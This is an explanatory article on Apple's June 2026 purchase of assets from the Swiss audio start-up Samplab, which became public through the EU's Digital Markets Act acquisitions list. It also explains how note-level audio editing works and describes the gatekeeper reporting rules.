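# Apple's purchase of assets from Samplab, and the EU disclosure that revealed it

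## What Apple bought and how it became known

On 19 October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, updated a public web list of acquisitions by the largest technology companies. The new entry was Apple's deal with Samplab, a small Swiss company whose software let musicians change single notes inside recorded audio. The companies had made the deal in June, but Apple had not announced it. Mendes (2026) reported the update the same day in *Apple acquires AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music* and quoted the notice.

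The European Commission keeps the list under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU regulation that imposes special duties on gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a company whose platforms form an important gateway between businesses and consumers, which can let it act as a bottleneck in the digital economy, as Pingen explains in the legal journal eucrim. Apple has been a gatekeeper since 5 September 2023, when the Commission issued *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), a decision on its app store, operating system and web browser. Gatekeepers have to tell the Commission about acquisitions they intend to make in the digital sector, and a purchase this small might otherwise have stayed private.

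### The wording of the notice

According to the notice, Apple, through an unnamed subsidiary, "will acquire certain assets" of Samplab GmbH and "offer employment to and hire certain Samplab employees". (GmbH is the German abbreviation for a limited liability company.)

According to this wording, Apple bought assets from Samplab, while the company stayed with its owners. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. AppleInsider's *AI audio firm Samplab acquired by Apple to boost Logic Pro* (2026) and Moneycab's *Das KI-Audio-Unternehmen Samplab wurde von Apple übernommen* (2026) both describe a takeover of the firm in their titles, although Moneycab goes on to describe the assets and job offers correctly. Belfiore (2026) stays closer to the notice in his summary of *Apple rachète Samplab, l'app d'édition audio dopée à l'IA*, where he writes that Apple took over part of the assets and is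 offering jobs to part of the staff.

The notice also uses the future tense. A gatekeeper informs the Commission of a deal while it is still planned, so "will acquire" describes what Apple intended in June, about four months before the public could read the notice. That sentence does not show how many people received an offer, how many accepted, or whether anyone has started work. IBTimes UK's *Apple Acquires Samplab's AI Audio App as the European Commission Requires 'Gatekeeper'* (2026) says Apple has already "hired staff", which is more than the notice supports.

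There is at least some outside evidence that the asset purchase went through. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple übernimmt «Ascend.io» und Schweizer KI-Audio-Startup «Samplab»*, found in early November that samplab.com led visitors to Apple's website. The domain was therefore probably among the assets. No comparable evidence of the hiring has emerged.

Journalists often call deals of this type acqui-hires, meaning that the buyer mainly wants the company's staff. Mendes uses the term for Apple's agreement with Huxe, another AI audio start-up, which the Commission had added to its list earlier in October. The term also fits the Samplab deal if Apple wanted the people who wrote the software more than the software itself, but the notice includes both without ranking them.

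### Samplab and its founders

Samplab sold its program as a desktop application and as a plugin that ran inside a digital audio workstation (DAW) such as Apple's Logic Pro, which is software for recording, editing and mixing music. Samplab promised on its home page, *The ultimate audio editor for musicians*, that users could edit audio files as if they were working with MIDI. MIDI is a format that stores music as note instructions (pitch, start, length, loudness) rather than as sound. The program could also split a mixed recording into stems, which are separate audio tracks for parts such as the vocals or the drums.

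Manuel Fritsche and Gian-Marco Hutter founded Samplab in Zurich in 2020. Its "About" page, signed only by the two founders, described the company as a team of friends who loved music and engineering. In an interview for *Designing AI VSTs for Generative Audio Workstations*, a late 2023 article on midi.org, Hutter said that he and Fritsche met while studying electrical engineering and concentrated on machine learning during their master's degrees. (VST is a common plugin format.) Fritsche's machine learning research helped them win a Swiss government grant for turning academic projects into viable businesses, which let them work on their technology as university employees. The interviewer calls Hutter a close personal friend, so this is best read as the founders' own account, though nothing in the later reporting contradicts it.

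In an interview for venture.ch's *Effortless music creation*, Samplab's founders recalled first trying several other ideas for making music production easier, which looked good on paper but met too small a need to be worth pursuing. Their first release was a simple plugin, which they gave away to find testers. According to Hutter, music blogs picked it up, it spread faster than the founders had expected, and they then built more advanced features on top of the free tier. In January 2023, Sandzer-Bell (2023) described the then-new second version, Samplab 2, which could convert audio to MIDI and let users edit individual notes.

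The grant is the only funding that Hutter mentions, and the commercial register shows no outside owners. OnlineInfo.ch's *Samplab GmbH* (2026), a printout of Swiss register data, is dated 16 June 2026, one day before the reported date of the deal. It lists Samplab as an active company with a capital of 20,000 Swiss francs, the legal minimum for a GmbH, and a stated purpose of developing and selling software, especially for music and audio. Its registered seat was in Altstätten, in the canton of St. Gallen, not in Zurich, where several reports place it. Fritsche and Hutter were the only people listed. Both were partners and managers, Fritsche as chairman of the management, and each could sign for the company alone. Since a Swiss GmbH has to register all of its partners, the two founders apparently owned the whole company. Such an entry would not include grants or loans, so the printout does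 not show how much money the company had raised.

Estimates of Samplab's staff size are unreliable. 杨 (2026), relaying AppleInsider's report for the Chinese site DoNews in *苹果收购 AI 音频编辑公司 Samplab*, says the company had no more than ten employees and adds that, judging by LinkedIn profiles, perhaps only the two founders still worked there. LinkedIn profiles are a poor guide to headcount because people update them late or not at all. Still, the estimate suggests that Apple hired at most about ten people, and the "certain employees" in the notice may have been just the founders, Fritsche and Hutter.

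### The end of the service

Rechsteiner, who gives the most detailed account of what followed the deal, tentatively dates it to 17 June. MacRumors' *Apple Buys AI Audio Editing App Samplab* (2026) and Mendes also place it in June. At the end of June, Samplab announced that it would discontinue its service, and it refunded the unused part of annual subscriptions. The service continued until 17 September, giving customers about eleven weeks to finish projects or find a replacement.

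The refunds went to customers who had paid for a year in advance. Samplab's home page had listed a free plan, limited to ten seconds of mono audio per file, and two larger plans, Premium and Complete, billed monthly or yearly.

iTouch.hu's *Apple új AI technológiával turbózná fel a Logic Pro-t* (2026) has a different version of events, with Samplab shutting its website and its social media accounts immediately after the acquisition. That sits badly with Rechsteiner's chronology, in which Samplab announced the closure only at the end of June and kept the service running until 17 September. The website had closed by the time the news broke in October, but no source fixes the day, and iTouch.hu gives none for the social media accounts either.

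For users, the September date probably mattered more than what happened to the website. Hutter said in 2023 that Samplab's AI model took too long to run on a customer's own computer, so the company ran it as an online service, and the plugin and desktop application were only the front end. If that was still the design in 2026, installed copies, including those of customers who had paid, lost their main functions when the servers stopped.

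The legal entity continued after the product ended. Rechsteiner reports that in early July the company became Quitten GmbH, which the two founders also own. His German phrase could mean either a change of name or a merger into a second company of theirs. Either would make sense if Apple had acquired the Samplab name with the other assets, but nobody has confirmed that it did. There is no report of a liquidation, and the June printout shows none, though it predates the deal. A Swiss company in liquidation has to add "in liquidation" to its name, and Rechsteiner gives the new name without those words. This only hints that the company is not in liquidation, because journalists often shorten company names.

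| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fritsche and Hutter found Samplab in Zurich | Samplab |
| January 2023 | Samplab 2 is new on the market | Sandzer-Bell |
| 16 June 2026 | Register data show an active company with the founders as its only partners | OnlineInfo.ch |
| 17 June 2026 | Reported date of the deal with Apple | Rechsteiner |
| End of June 2026 | Samplab announces the closure and refunds annual plans | Rechsteiner |
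| Early July 2026 | The company becomes Quitten GmbH | Rechsteiner |
| 17 September 2026 | The service ends | Rechsteiner |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the notice | Mendes |
| By 3 November 2026 | samplab.com redirects to Apple's website | Rechsteiner |

### What nobody has disclosed

The notice covers only the buyer, the seller, the acquisition of some assets and the plan to hire some staff. Almost everything else in this chronology comes from journalists, register data and Samplab's own pages. Neither company has added to the notice. Moneycab wrote on 23 October that neither Apple nor Samplab had commented publicly, and no statement by Fritsche or Hutter about the sale has surfaced since.

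The price is unknown, which Rechsteiner notes is usual for Apple's purchases. The founders appear to have been the only owners, so there was no listed parent company or investment fund whose accounts might later reveal it. No one has published a list of the assets either. The note-editing software is an obvious guess and the domain name a reasonable one, but it is not publicly known whether Apple also acquired patents, training data or customer records. It is also not public how many people moved to Apple, who they are or where they now work.

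Apple also has not said why it bought the assets. AppleInsider thought Apple would probably use them to extend Logic Pro, and MacRumors suggested they could be used in Logic Pro or GarageBand, Apple's simpler music program. Two weeks later, Rechsteiner still described Apple's plans for the technology as open.

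## How software can change one note inside a recording

Samplab's main product was a note-level editor, software that can change the pitch, timing or length of one note in a recording where several notes sound together. If a pianist hits one wrong key in an otherwise good take, a producer can correct that note and keep everything else, including the sound of that piano.

Four more common kinds of audio software do related jobs. Suppose a recording contains a singer and a piano, and the piano plays a C major chord (the notes C, E and G).

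- Stem separation splits the recording into a vocal track and a piano track, but the three notes of the chord stay together. Logic Pro already splits stems, while editing single notes in chords would be new to it, according to AppleInsider.
- Audio-to-MIDI transcription produces a list of the notes. A musician can change the E in that list, but has to play the result on another instrument, so the recorded piano sound is lost. Sandzer-Bell names this as the main drawback of Basic Pitch, a free transcription tool from Spotify.
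- Pitch-shifting the whole clip moves every note by the same interval. It can turn C major into B major but never into C minor, because only the middle note differs between C major and C minor.
- Text-to-audio generation creates a new recording from a written description and does not need an existing one.

In July 2023, Samplab also released TextToSample, a free program that made short audio samples from a text prompt. Gotti (2023), in *TextToSample Is A Free AI Sample Generator Plugin!*, reports that it ran on the "small" version of MusicGen, Meta's open-source music generator. Users could also add their own sample to the prompt, according to MusicRadar's *Generate unlimited free samples with AI*. Because the model came from Meta, TextToSample reveals little about Samplab's own technology.

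### How Samplab's editor worked

The first plugin appeared in the summer of 2021. Rintoul (2021) quoted Samplab's description of it on a music software forum on 27 August of that year, and Synthtopia, a music technology site, printed the same description from the developers. The process had four steps:

1. The user dragged an audio file into the plugin, which sent it to Samplab's server.
2. The server separated the notes and returned them.
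3. Samplab generated a MIDI file of the notes, which the user dragged onto a track in the DAW.
4. The plugin then worked like a virtual instrument. The DAW sent it the MIDI notes, with any changes the user had made, and the plugin played them in the sound of the original recording.

The developers wrote that the result should sound the same as the original file if the user changed nothing. A Synthtopia reader who tried the plugin on a Mac found a folder of sliced samples on the computer, so the server probably sent back a separate piece of audio for each note. The reader heard flaws in individual slices, but they were less noticeable when the slices played together close to their original pitches.

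The first version could handle at most 127 notes per sample. This limit may come from the MIDI format, which has 127 usable values for a note's loudness. According to a later Samplab feature list, the software spread the notes of a recording across this loudness range, presumably so that each value could trigger a different recorded note.

A desktop version followed in January 2022. It added features to those in the plugin, including key detection, automatic matching of key and tempo, and controls for making notes longer or changing their volume (Nugent, 2022, *Samplab AI-Powered Sample Editor Is Now On Desktop*). The free Basic plan was already limited to ten seconds of mono audio per file. Premium cost $7.99 a month and allowed 100 seconds in stereo. Users needed an internet connection to upload new material but could work offline once the service had returned the MIDI.

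Samplab 2, released in early 2023, let users edit notes inside the plugin instead of going through the DAW. Rekkerd, a music software news site, reports that it could also edit drum hits, split a file into four stems (vocals, drums, bass and other instruments) and work on several files at once. Premium now cost $9.99 a month and had no fixed length limit, only a fair-use rule. The *Samplab* listing on MuseHub, an app store for musicians, shows version 2.4.0 in 2024, with processing still in the cloud.

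In June 2025 Samplab released a second paid product, Resynthesizer, which turned a one-shot sample (a recording of a single note or hit) into an instrument playable across a keyboard. Samplab's *Resynthesizer* page says it recreated the sound with its own synthesizer, on the customer's device, and could blend two samples into one. It therefore didn't depend on Samplab's servers the way the note editor did. KVR Audio's catalogue entry, *Resynthesizer*, lists it at €129.99, or €9.99 a month. Samplab also sold it with Premium as the Complete plan and offered a free trial limited to ten file loads.

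### What reviewers thought of it

Melodyne, an audio editor from the German company Celemony, was sold with note-level editing before Samplab was. Its Direct Note Access function shows the notes inside a chord as separate objects that the user can move. When Samplab's free plugin came out, MusicRadar found it "not as sophisticated" as Melodyne but still impressive. Rintoul, who had tried both, thought changing a pitch was easier in Samplab once it was set up, because the user only had to move a MIDI note.

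In a more detailed review of Samplab 2, Sandzer-Bell calls Melodyne the gold standard and notes that it runs on the user's own computer, though it cost $499 at the time. He found Samplab's pitch detection generally good, with occasional wrong notes, especially in samples with heavy effects. A more awkward fault was that the software sometimes treated several notes in the audio as one long MIDI note. When he moved that note, the others moved with it and went out of key. He could partly fix this by slicing the MIDI note by hand. He also found that small pitch changes worked best, since larger ones were more likely to add artifacts, which are unwanted sounds created by the processing.

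These impressions come from a few users and reviewers, and some of the other coverage is promotional. Bedroom Producers Blog (2023) marked its article on Samplab 2 as sponsored, and KVR Audio's *Samplab* page had only one user review. Nobody appears to have published a test that measures Samplab's accuracy.

No known paper or patent by Samplab, Fritsche or Hutter describes the models either. A recent patent application could still be secret, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. The founders told venture.ch only that their editing algorithm used machine learning. The methods in the rest of this section come from other people's published research. They show how a program like Samplab can work, but Samplab may have combined them differently or used something else.

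### Why the notes of a chord are hard to separate

When a piano string, a guitar string or a voice produces a note, it vibrates at several frequencies at once. The lowest is the fundamental, f₀, which listeners normally hear as the pitch. The others are harmonics, and they lie close to whole-number multiples of the fundamental:

fₙ = n × f₀

The first harmonic is the fundamental itself. The relative strength of the harmonics is a large part of what makes a piano sound different from a flute. A chord of three notes therefore contains three series of frequencies. For C major in the middle of the keyboard, in hertz (Hz, cycles per second), they are:

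| Harmonic | C4 | E4 | G4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 261.6 | 329.6 | 392.0 |
| 2 | 523.3 | 659.3 | 784.0 |
| 3 | 784.9 | 988.9 | 1,176.0 |
| 4 | 1,046.5 | 1,318.5 | 1,568.0 |
| 5 | 1,308.1 | 1,648.1 | 1,960.0 |
| 6 | 1,569.8 | 1,977.8 | 2,352.0 |

The third harmonic of C4 (784.9 Hz) and the second harmonic of G4 (784.0 Hz) are less than 1 Hz apart. The sixth harmonic of C4 and the fourth of G4 are less than 2 Hz apart. The fifth harmonic of C4 and the fourth of E4 are about 10 Hz apart.

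Audio software usually measures frequencies with a short-time Fourier transform (STFT). This cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows and calculates how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The spacing between frequencies on the grid equals the sampling rate divided by the number of samples in the window. With a common sampling rate of 44,100 samples per second and a window of 4,096 samples, the spacing is about 10.8 Hz. All three gaps above are smaller than that, so the harmonics in each pair blur together.

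A longer window can separate closer frequencies, but it shows less precisely when sounds occur. This 93-millisecond window is too short to tell 784.0 Hz from 784.9 Hz. That would take at least 1.1 seconds, which is longer than many notes last and would hide exactly when they start. For low notes, even the fundamentals can be too close together. In *Harmonica*, Ou, Martel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 2,048-sample window at 16,000 samples per second, which measures frequencies at intervals of 7.8 Hz. That is the same as the distance between C3 (130.8 Hz) and the next note up, C♯3 (138.6 Hz).

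Where two harmonics coincide, the software can measure only their sum, which depends on how the two waves line up as well as on their strengths. Two waves of strength 1 can add up to 2 if their peaks coincide, or cancel to 0 if the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other. So the sum alone is not enough to determine how much of the sound belongs to C4 and how much to G4. The software needs other clues, such as the strength of each note's remaining harmonics or what a piano usually sounds like. Octaves are harder because every harmonic of the upper note coincides with a harmonic of the lower one.

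### Turning C major into C minor

To turn the chord into C minor, a note-level editor has to lower E4 by one semitone, to E♭4, and leave the other two notes alone. Lowering a note by a semitone means multiplying all its frequencies by 2^(−1/12), or about 0.944. The fundamental of E4 moves from 329.6 to 311.1 Hz, its second harmonic from 659.3 to 622.3 Hz, its third from 988.9 to 933.4 Hz and its fourth from 1,318.5 to 1,244.5 Hz.

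Suppose the software has wrongly assigned the fifth harmonic of C4, at 1,308.1 Hz, to E4. Lowering E4 to E♭4 then lowers that harmonic too, to 1,234.7 Hz. C4 loses one of its harmonics, so its tone changes even though nobody edited it. The moved harmonic is also about 10 Hz below the fourth harmonic of the new E♭4, close enough for the two to produce an audible flutter of about ten beats per second.

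The software can make the opposite mistake and assign E4's fourth harmonic to C4. That harmonic then stays at 1,318.5 Hz while the rest of E4 moves down, leaving a faint trace of the old E in the minor chord.

If the software splits the sound at 784 Hz wrongly between C4 and G4, this edit isn't affected, because neither note moves and the two parts still add up to the original sound. The error would matter if the user moved G4, because part of C4's third harmonic would move with it. This may be why the Synthtopia reader heard more flaws in slices played alone than in the slices played together.

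### Separating notes with masks

A common way to divide up a recording is a time-frequency mask, which is a set of numbers that determines how much of each point on the STFT grid belongs to a given source. A source can be a singer, an instrument or a single note. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SubRoformer*, give the standard form, which for one point on the grid is:

Ŝⱼ(f, t) = Mⱼ(f, t) × X(f, t)

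Here X(f, t) is the recording at frequency f and time t, Mⱼ(f, t) is the mask for source j, and Ŝⱼ(f, t) is the software's estimate of that source. If the software estimates that C4 supplies one third of the sound near 784 Hz and G4 two thirds, the masks at that point are 1/3 for C4 and 2/3 for G4. Where the sound clearly comes from one note, that note's mask is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. An inverse STFT then turns each estimate back into sound.

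Simple masks like these change only the strength of the sound. If two harmonics partly cancel each other, the recording can be weaker at that point than either note alone, and no mask between 0 and 1 can restore them. Some systems therefore use complex masks, which can also raise the strength and shift the phase (the wave's position in its cycle).

Researchers worked on separating notes long before they used neural networks. In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Every (2006) treated each note as a combination of partials (its separate frequencies), a transient (the short burst at the start) and noise. In another York thesis, *Iterative Separation of Note Events from Single-Channel Polyphonic Recordings*, Delgado Castro (2019) estimated and separated the notes in repeated steps. Today the numbers in a mask usually come from a neural network trained on mixtures whose parts are known.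 To train a network to separate stems, researchers can use songs that have separate tracks. Single notes from real performances rarely exist as separate recordings, so researchers have to build mixtures from libraries of recorded notes.

Chou, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) did this in *On a Separate Note* with 25,729 mixtures containing 743,920 notes. Their system, NoteSep, is to their knowledge the first to use deep learning for score-informed note separation, in which the software also receives a list of each note's pitch, start time and end time. Their claim concerns published research. Samplab had offered a note editor based on machine learning since 2021, without explaining how it worked.

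NoteSep has two stages. In the first, a network called NoteGrab extracts one note at a time, using its pitch, start and end from the list. Because it handles each note independently, it can give the same sound to two notes. The second stage compares all the notes that sound together and divides the recording among them:

Aᵢ = wᵢ / Σₖ wₖ

At each point on the grid, wᵢ is the corrected estimate of note i's strength, and the sum covers all the notes. Aᵢ is the mask for note i. The masks normally add up to 1, so the software doesn't lose any of the recording or use any part of it twice.

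Chou and colleagues show the effect on a piano chord containing A♭4 and A♭5, which are an octave apart. The second harmonic of the lower note coincides with the fundamental of the upper one near 831 Hz. There, NoteGrab assigned the two notes more sound in total than the recording contained, and the second stage reduced both estimates. Near 1,660 Hz, the second stage moved some of the sound from the lower note to the upper one.

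### Finding the notes first

NoteSep needs a list of the notes, but someone who drags a loop into a program like Samplab usually has only the audio. The software has to find the notes itself, a task called transcription.

Harmonica, for example, is a family of transcription networks from the music software company BandLab. Each network starts with a frequency grid whose points are a fixed musical interval apart, three to each semitone, so low notes get finer spacing than in an STFT. It then estimates, for each pitch at each moment, whether a note is starting, sounding or ending. A final step turns these estimates into a list of notes.

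To distinguish fundamentals from harmonics of lower notes, the network compares each frequency with its multiples and its fractions. Sound at the multiples suggests that the frequency is a fundamental, while sound at the fractions suggests that it may be a harmonic of something lower. In the C major chord, G4 and C4 can explain the strong sound at 784 Hz without a fourth note, because there is also sound at one half of that frequency (392 Hz) and at one third (261.6 Hz). Taken alone, the sound at twice 784 Hz would suggest a separate note, G5. When Ou and colleagues removed the layers that make these comparisons, the network found a smaller share of the notes correctly, and its score fell from 0.889 to 0.822, where 1 is perfect.

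Other systems write out the notes one after another, as a language model writes words. *MuScriptor* (Rouard, Krause and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for recordings with several instruments. Its network takes five seconds of audio at a time and produces a sequence of codes for the pitch, timing and instrument of each note.

Mistakes in this step carry over into the editing. If the software misses a note, it has no separate mask for that note, and the sound ends up in another note's mask. This kind of mistake could explain why Sandzer-Bell found several notes stuck to one MIDI note, though he could see only the result and not the cause.

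### Changing the note and rebuilding the sound

After isolating a note, the software has to change its pitch and length independently. Playing the audio more slowly lowers the pitch but also lengthens the note, by about 6% for a drop of one semitone. The software can instead process the separated audio directly, or it can use resynthesis, which means measuring the note and generating a new version.

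The simplest form is additive resynthesis, which builds a note out of sine waves, one for each harmonic:

ŝ(t) = Σₙ aₙ(t) × sin(2π × n × f₀ × t + φₙ)

In this formula, aₙ(t) is the strength of harmonic n as it changes over time, and φₙ is its starting phase. To lower E4 to E♭4, the software changes f₀ from 329.6 Hz to 311.1 Hz and keeps the other values. All the harmonics then move together, and the note keeps its length.

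Sine waves are less suitable for the knock of a piano hammer or the breath in a flute. Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for iPad* describes spectral resynthesis as the better method for drums and for recordings of whole chords. This method divides the sound into many narrow frequency bands and fills each with the right amount of sine waves or filtered noise. A program can also combine the two methods. Samplab's Resynthesizer generated the harmonic and percussive parts of a sample separately, as Rekkerd's *Samplab releases Resynthesizer plugin at intro offer* explains.

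Resynthesis can fill in harmonics that a mask could not recover, but the new sound may differ from the old one. Bedroom Producers Blog's *Samplab releases Resynthesizer AI-Powered Sample Rebuilder Plugin* (2025), another sponsored article, says that the plugin sometimes matched the original almost perfectly and at other times produced something unexpected. Such differences are a bigger problem when correcting a recording than when inventing sounds. Samplab's promise that an unedited file would sound like the original fits masks somewhat better than full resynthesis, because masks that add up to 1 return the original recording, but it does not establish which method the note editor used.

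### How well recent systems perform

Researchers usually measure separation with the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), in decibels (dB):

SDR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the true source / energy of the error)

At a signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) of 10 dB, the error has one tenth of the energy of the true source, and at 0 dB it has the same energy. A variant called SI-SDR is unaffected by differences in overall loudness.

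For transcription, the usual measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct notes / (2 × correct notes + false notes + missed notes)

For an onset F1 score, a note usually counts as correct if its pitch is right and it starts within 50 milliseconds of the true time. Stricter versions also check when the note ends or which instrument played it. *Advancing Multi-Instrument Music Transcription* (2026), which describes a 2025 competition, gives the example of a program that finds two of three notes and adds no false ones, for an F1 score of 0.8.

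| Task | System | Test recordings | Measure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stems, no extra training songs | SubRoFormer | MUSDB18-HQ, 50 songs | Mean SDR | 10.63 dB | Wu and colleagues |
| Four stems, 500 extra training songs | SubRoFormer | MUSDB18-HQ, 50 songs | Mean SDR | 11.59 dB | Wu and colleagues |
| Single notes, with a note list | NoteSep | SCNS-Eval, 3,473 notes | Median SI-SDR | 7.39 dB | Chou and colleagues |
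| Transcription of solo piano | Harmonica | MAESTRO | Onset F1 | 0.968 | Ou and colleagues |
| Transcription of distorted guitar | Harmonica | GOAT | Onset F1 | 0.750 | Ou and colleagues |
| Transcription of full mixes | MuScriptor | 372 varied tracks | Onset F1 | 0.604 | Rouard and colleagues |

Stem separation is already good enough for many uses. An SDR of 11.59 dB means the error has about 7% of the stem's energy. An older system, BS-RoFormer, averages slightly higher, at 11.99 dB, when trained on extra songs, but it needs three networks where SubRoFormer uses one. The most relevant stem for note editing is the one researchers call "other", which holds guitars, keyboards and everything else except vocals, bass and drums. It contains many of a song's chords, and it had SubRoFormer's lowest score in both tests.

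Separating single notes is less accurate. NoteSep's median score of 7.39 dB means the error has about 18% of the note's energy. The best older method in the same test, which matches the recording against templates of notes, reached 2.49 dB, or about 56%. Chou and colleagues also ran Melodyne. It found 54% of the notes at the right pitch and time, and on those notes it scored −3.88 dB against 9.24 dB for NoteSep. However, NoteSep received the correct list of notes, while Melodyne had to find them from the audio, and Chou and colleagues say the two are not directly comparable.

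They also tested the editing itself, with 13,892 changes to pitch, timing and loudness. They scored the results with a measure based on a model of human hearing, where higher is better. The complete edited recordings scored 71.08, compared with 43.40 for the template method. The changed notes on their own scored only 40.09, so much of the remaining damage was in those notes, and the rest of the music partly covered it.

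The researchers built the mixtures for these tests from recorded notes. On real recordings, they could check only whole instruments, by adding up each one's notes. NoteSep reached a median SDR of 6.83 dB on ten quartets but only 1.53 dB on four orchestral pieces. It also works at 16,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz, including much of the brightness of cymbals and strings. A commercial editor would need to keep those frequencies.

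Transcription is close to solved for a clean recording of one piano, but much less so for a whole band. Software can still follow a piano fairly easily in a small group. *Phase-Based Onset Enhancement for Piano Transcription in Ensemble Settings* (2026) reports an onset F1 score of 0.947 for the piano part in trios, and 0.839 when the end of each note also had to be right. On full mixes from many genres, MuScriptor scored 0.604, compared with 0.325 for the earlier system YourMT3+. MuScriptor's score fell to 0.482 when the end of the note and the instrument also had to be correct.

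Much of MuScriptor's improvement came from training on real music. Its onset score was 0.261 after training only on synthetic recordings, rose to 0.525 after training on 170,000 real recordings, and reached 0.604 after a final round on 300 carefully checked pieces. A company that wanted to edit notes in finished songs would therefore benefit from a large collection of real recordings with matching notes. It is not known whether Samplab had such a collection or what it trained on.

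The gap between solo recordings and full mixes also helps explain a step in Samplab 2. When a user loaded a file, Sandzer-Bell writes, the software offered to split it into stems before showing the notes. The note editor then processed fewer instruments at once, although any errors in the stems would carry over into the notes.

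## The EU rule that makes Apple report its acquisitions

Article 14 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) required Apple to tell the European Commission about the Samplab deal. The article applies to deals of any size, but it does not make gatekeepers such as Apple ask for permission. Merger law can require permission, but it mostly applies to much larger deals.

### Which deals a gatekeeper has to report

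The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of size and reach. It must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a "core platform service", such as an operating system or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

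Apple contested its gatekeeper status in court and lost. iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reported the ruling on iOS and the App Store on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the reported date of the Samplab deal. The Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate Apple's messaging service iMessage, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That decision doesn't affect the Samplab deal, because a gatekeeper must report its acquisitions anywhere in the digital sector, including music software, even though Logic Pro is not a core platform service.

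Apple must report a deal if it is a concentration and the target offers services in the digital sector or enables the collection of data. In EU merger law, a concentration is a lasting change in who controls a business or part of one. Whether Apple's purchase was a concentration is debatable, since Apple took only some assets and staff.

Samplab clearly met the second condition. The digital sector covers products and services that companies provide through "information society services", which are roughly paid services that customers request and receive online. Samplab sold subscriptions on its website and processed customers' files on its own servers. The DMA's definition of data explicitly includes sound recordings, so a company whose users upload audio arguably also enables the collection of data.

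Article 14 applied even though Samplab was based in Switzerland, outside the EU. It covers "any intended concentration" of the right kind, wherever the target is based. The gatekeeper has to state the companies' EU turnover and name the member states concerned, but there is no minimum for either. Samplab probably had some EU customers, since one of its plugins was priced in euros. The Commission's annual report also mentions a notice from Google about a deal with HTC, a Taiwanese company.

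The duty also applies whether or not the deal needs a merger filing. EU merger law requires a filing only if at least two of the companies each have an EU turnover above €250 million, or €100 million under an alternative test. Samplab never published its turnover, but at the $9.99 a month it charged for its Premium plan in 2023, it would have needed more than 800,000 subscribers to reach €100 million a year. National thresholds vary, but a company with about ten employees would rarely reach those either.

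For a deal like this one, the procedure is as follows:

1. Apple and Samplab conclude their agreement.
2. Apple informs the Commission before it carries the deal out. The law sets no number of days for this.
3. The Commission passes the information to the competition authorities of the member states.
4. Apple completes the deal. Article 14 does not make it wait for a reply.
5. The Commission publishes a short summary, at least four months after it received the information.

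### What the Commission receives and what the public sees

The Commission issued a four-page template for these notices on 14 July 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a legal commentary, finds that the template requests more information than Article 14 requires. The table compares both with the Samplab notice, as Mendes and other journalists reported it.

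| Information | Where the requirement comes from | In the public Samplab notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Article 14 | Yes, except the name of Apple's subsidiary |
| Target's field of activity | Article 14 | Yes, briefly |
| Nature of the deal | Article 14 | Yes: certain assets and certain employees |
| Rationale | Article 14 | None reported |
| EU and worldwide turnover | Article 14 | No |
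| Transaction value, or an estimate | Article 14 | No |
| Overlap with the gatekeeper's products | Template | No |
| Data the deal would let the gatekeeper collect | Template | No |
| Intellectual property and other valuable assets | Template | No |
| Merger filings in other jurisdictions | Template | No |

The Commission therefore probably knows the price Apple paid, or at least Apple's estimate of it. It may also know whether the assets included patents, and how far Apple thinks Samplab's software overlapped with Logic Pro and GarageBand. Apple's notice is not public, so outsiders can't check how fully Apple answered. But the Commission says in a staff document published with its April 2026 review of the DMA that gatekeepers have generally followed the template.

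The gatekeeper writes a separate, non-confidential summary for the public, of up to 500 words. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the DMA, the summary should identify the companies and their fields of activity and explain the nature and rationale of the deal, but the Commission does not list the price among these details.

Apple did not specify in the Samplab notice which assets it wanted, though the word limit left plenty of room to do so. The notice's sentence about the transaction, which Mendes quotes in full, is only 23 words long. The apparent lack of a clear rationale is more puzzling because the summary is supposed to include one. Journalists had to guess at Apple's plans, which suggests that the notice contains no reason or only a very general one.

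Asking the Commission for the full notice might not help. The Commission refused a request for documents about ByteDance's designation as a gatekeeper from a lawyer who had represented the company. The EU's General Court dismissed his challenge in February 2026, according to the Commission's annual report. Those were different documents, so the case does not settle how a request about Samplab would end, but companies usually call a price a business secret.

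### Why a June deal appeared in October

Article 14 requires the Commission to publish a list of reported acquisitions only once a year, but the Commission builds the list by adding entries throughout the year. It aims to publish each summary no earlier than four months after it receives the information. According to the staff document, this delay is meant to protect business secrets.

Four months is a minimum, so an entry can appear later. The Samplab entry seems to have appeared almost as soon as it could. The Commission updated the list on Monday 19 October, and if it received Apple's notice on 17 June, the four months had ended on Saturday 17 October.

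The Commission's list shows when the gatekeeper sent each notice. Rechsteiner tentatively dates the deal to 17 June, but that date fits the publication date so well that it may be the date of the notice instead. If so, Apple and Samplab had signed their agreement by that day, possibly some time earlier.

Apple's purchase of assets from invrs.io, a one-person company, followed a similar timetable, with a notice in October 2025 and publication in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026).

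### How many deals gatekeepers report

The Commission received 3 notices in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, for a total of 55. The 2024 figure has been revised since the previous annual report. In *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions*, Boyce (2026) highlighted the increase in 2025, when the number more than doubled.

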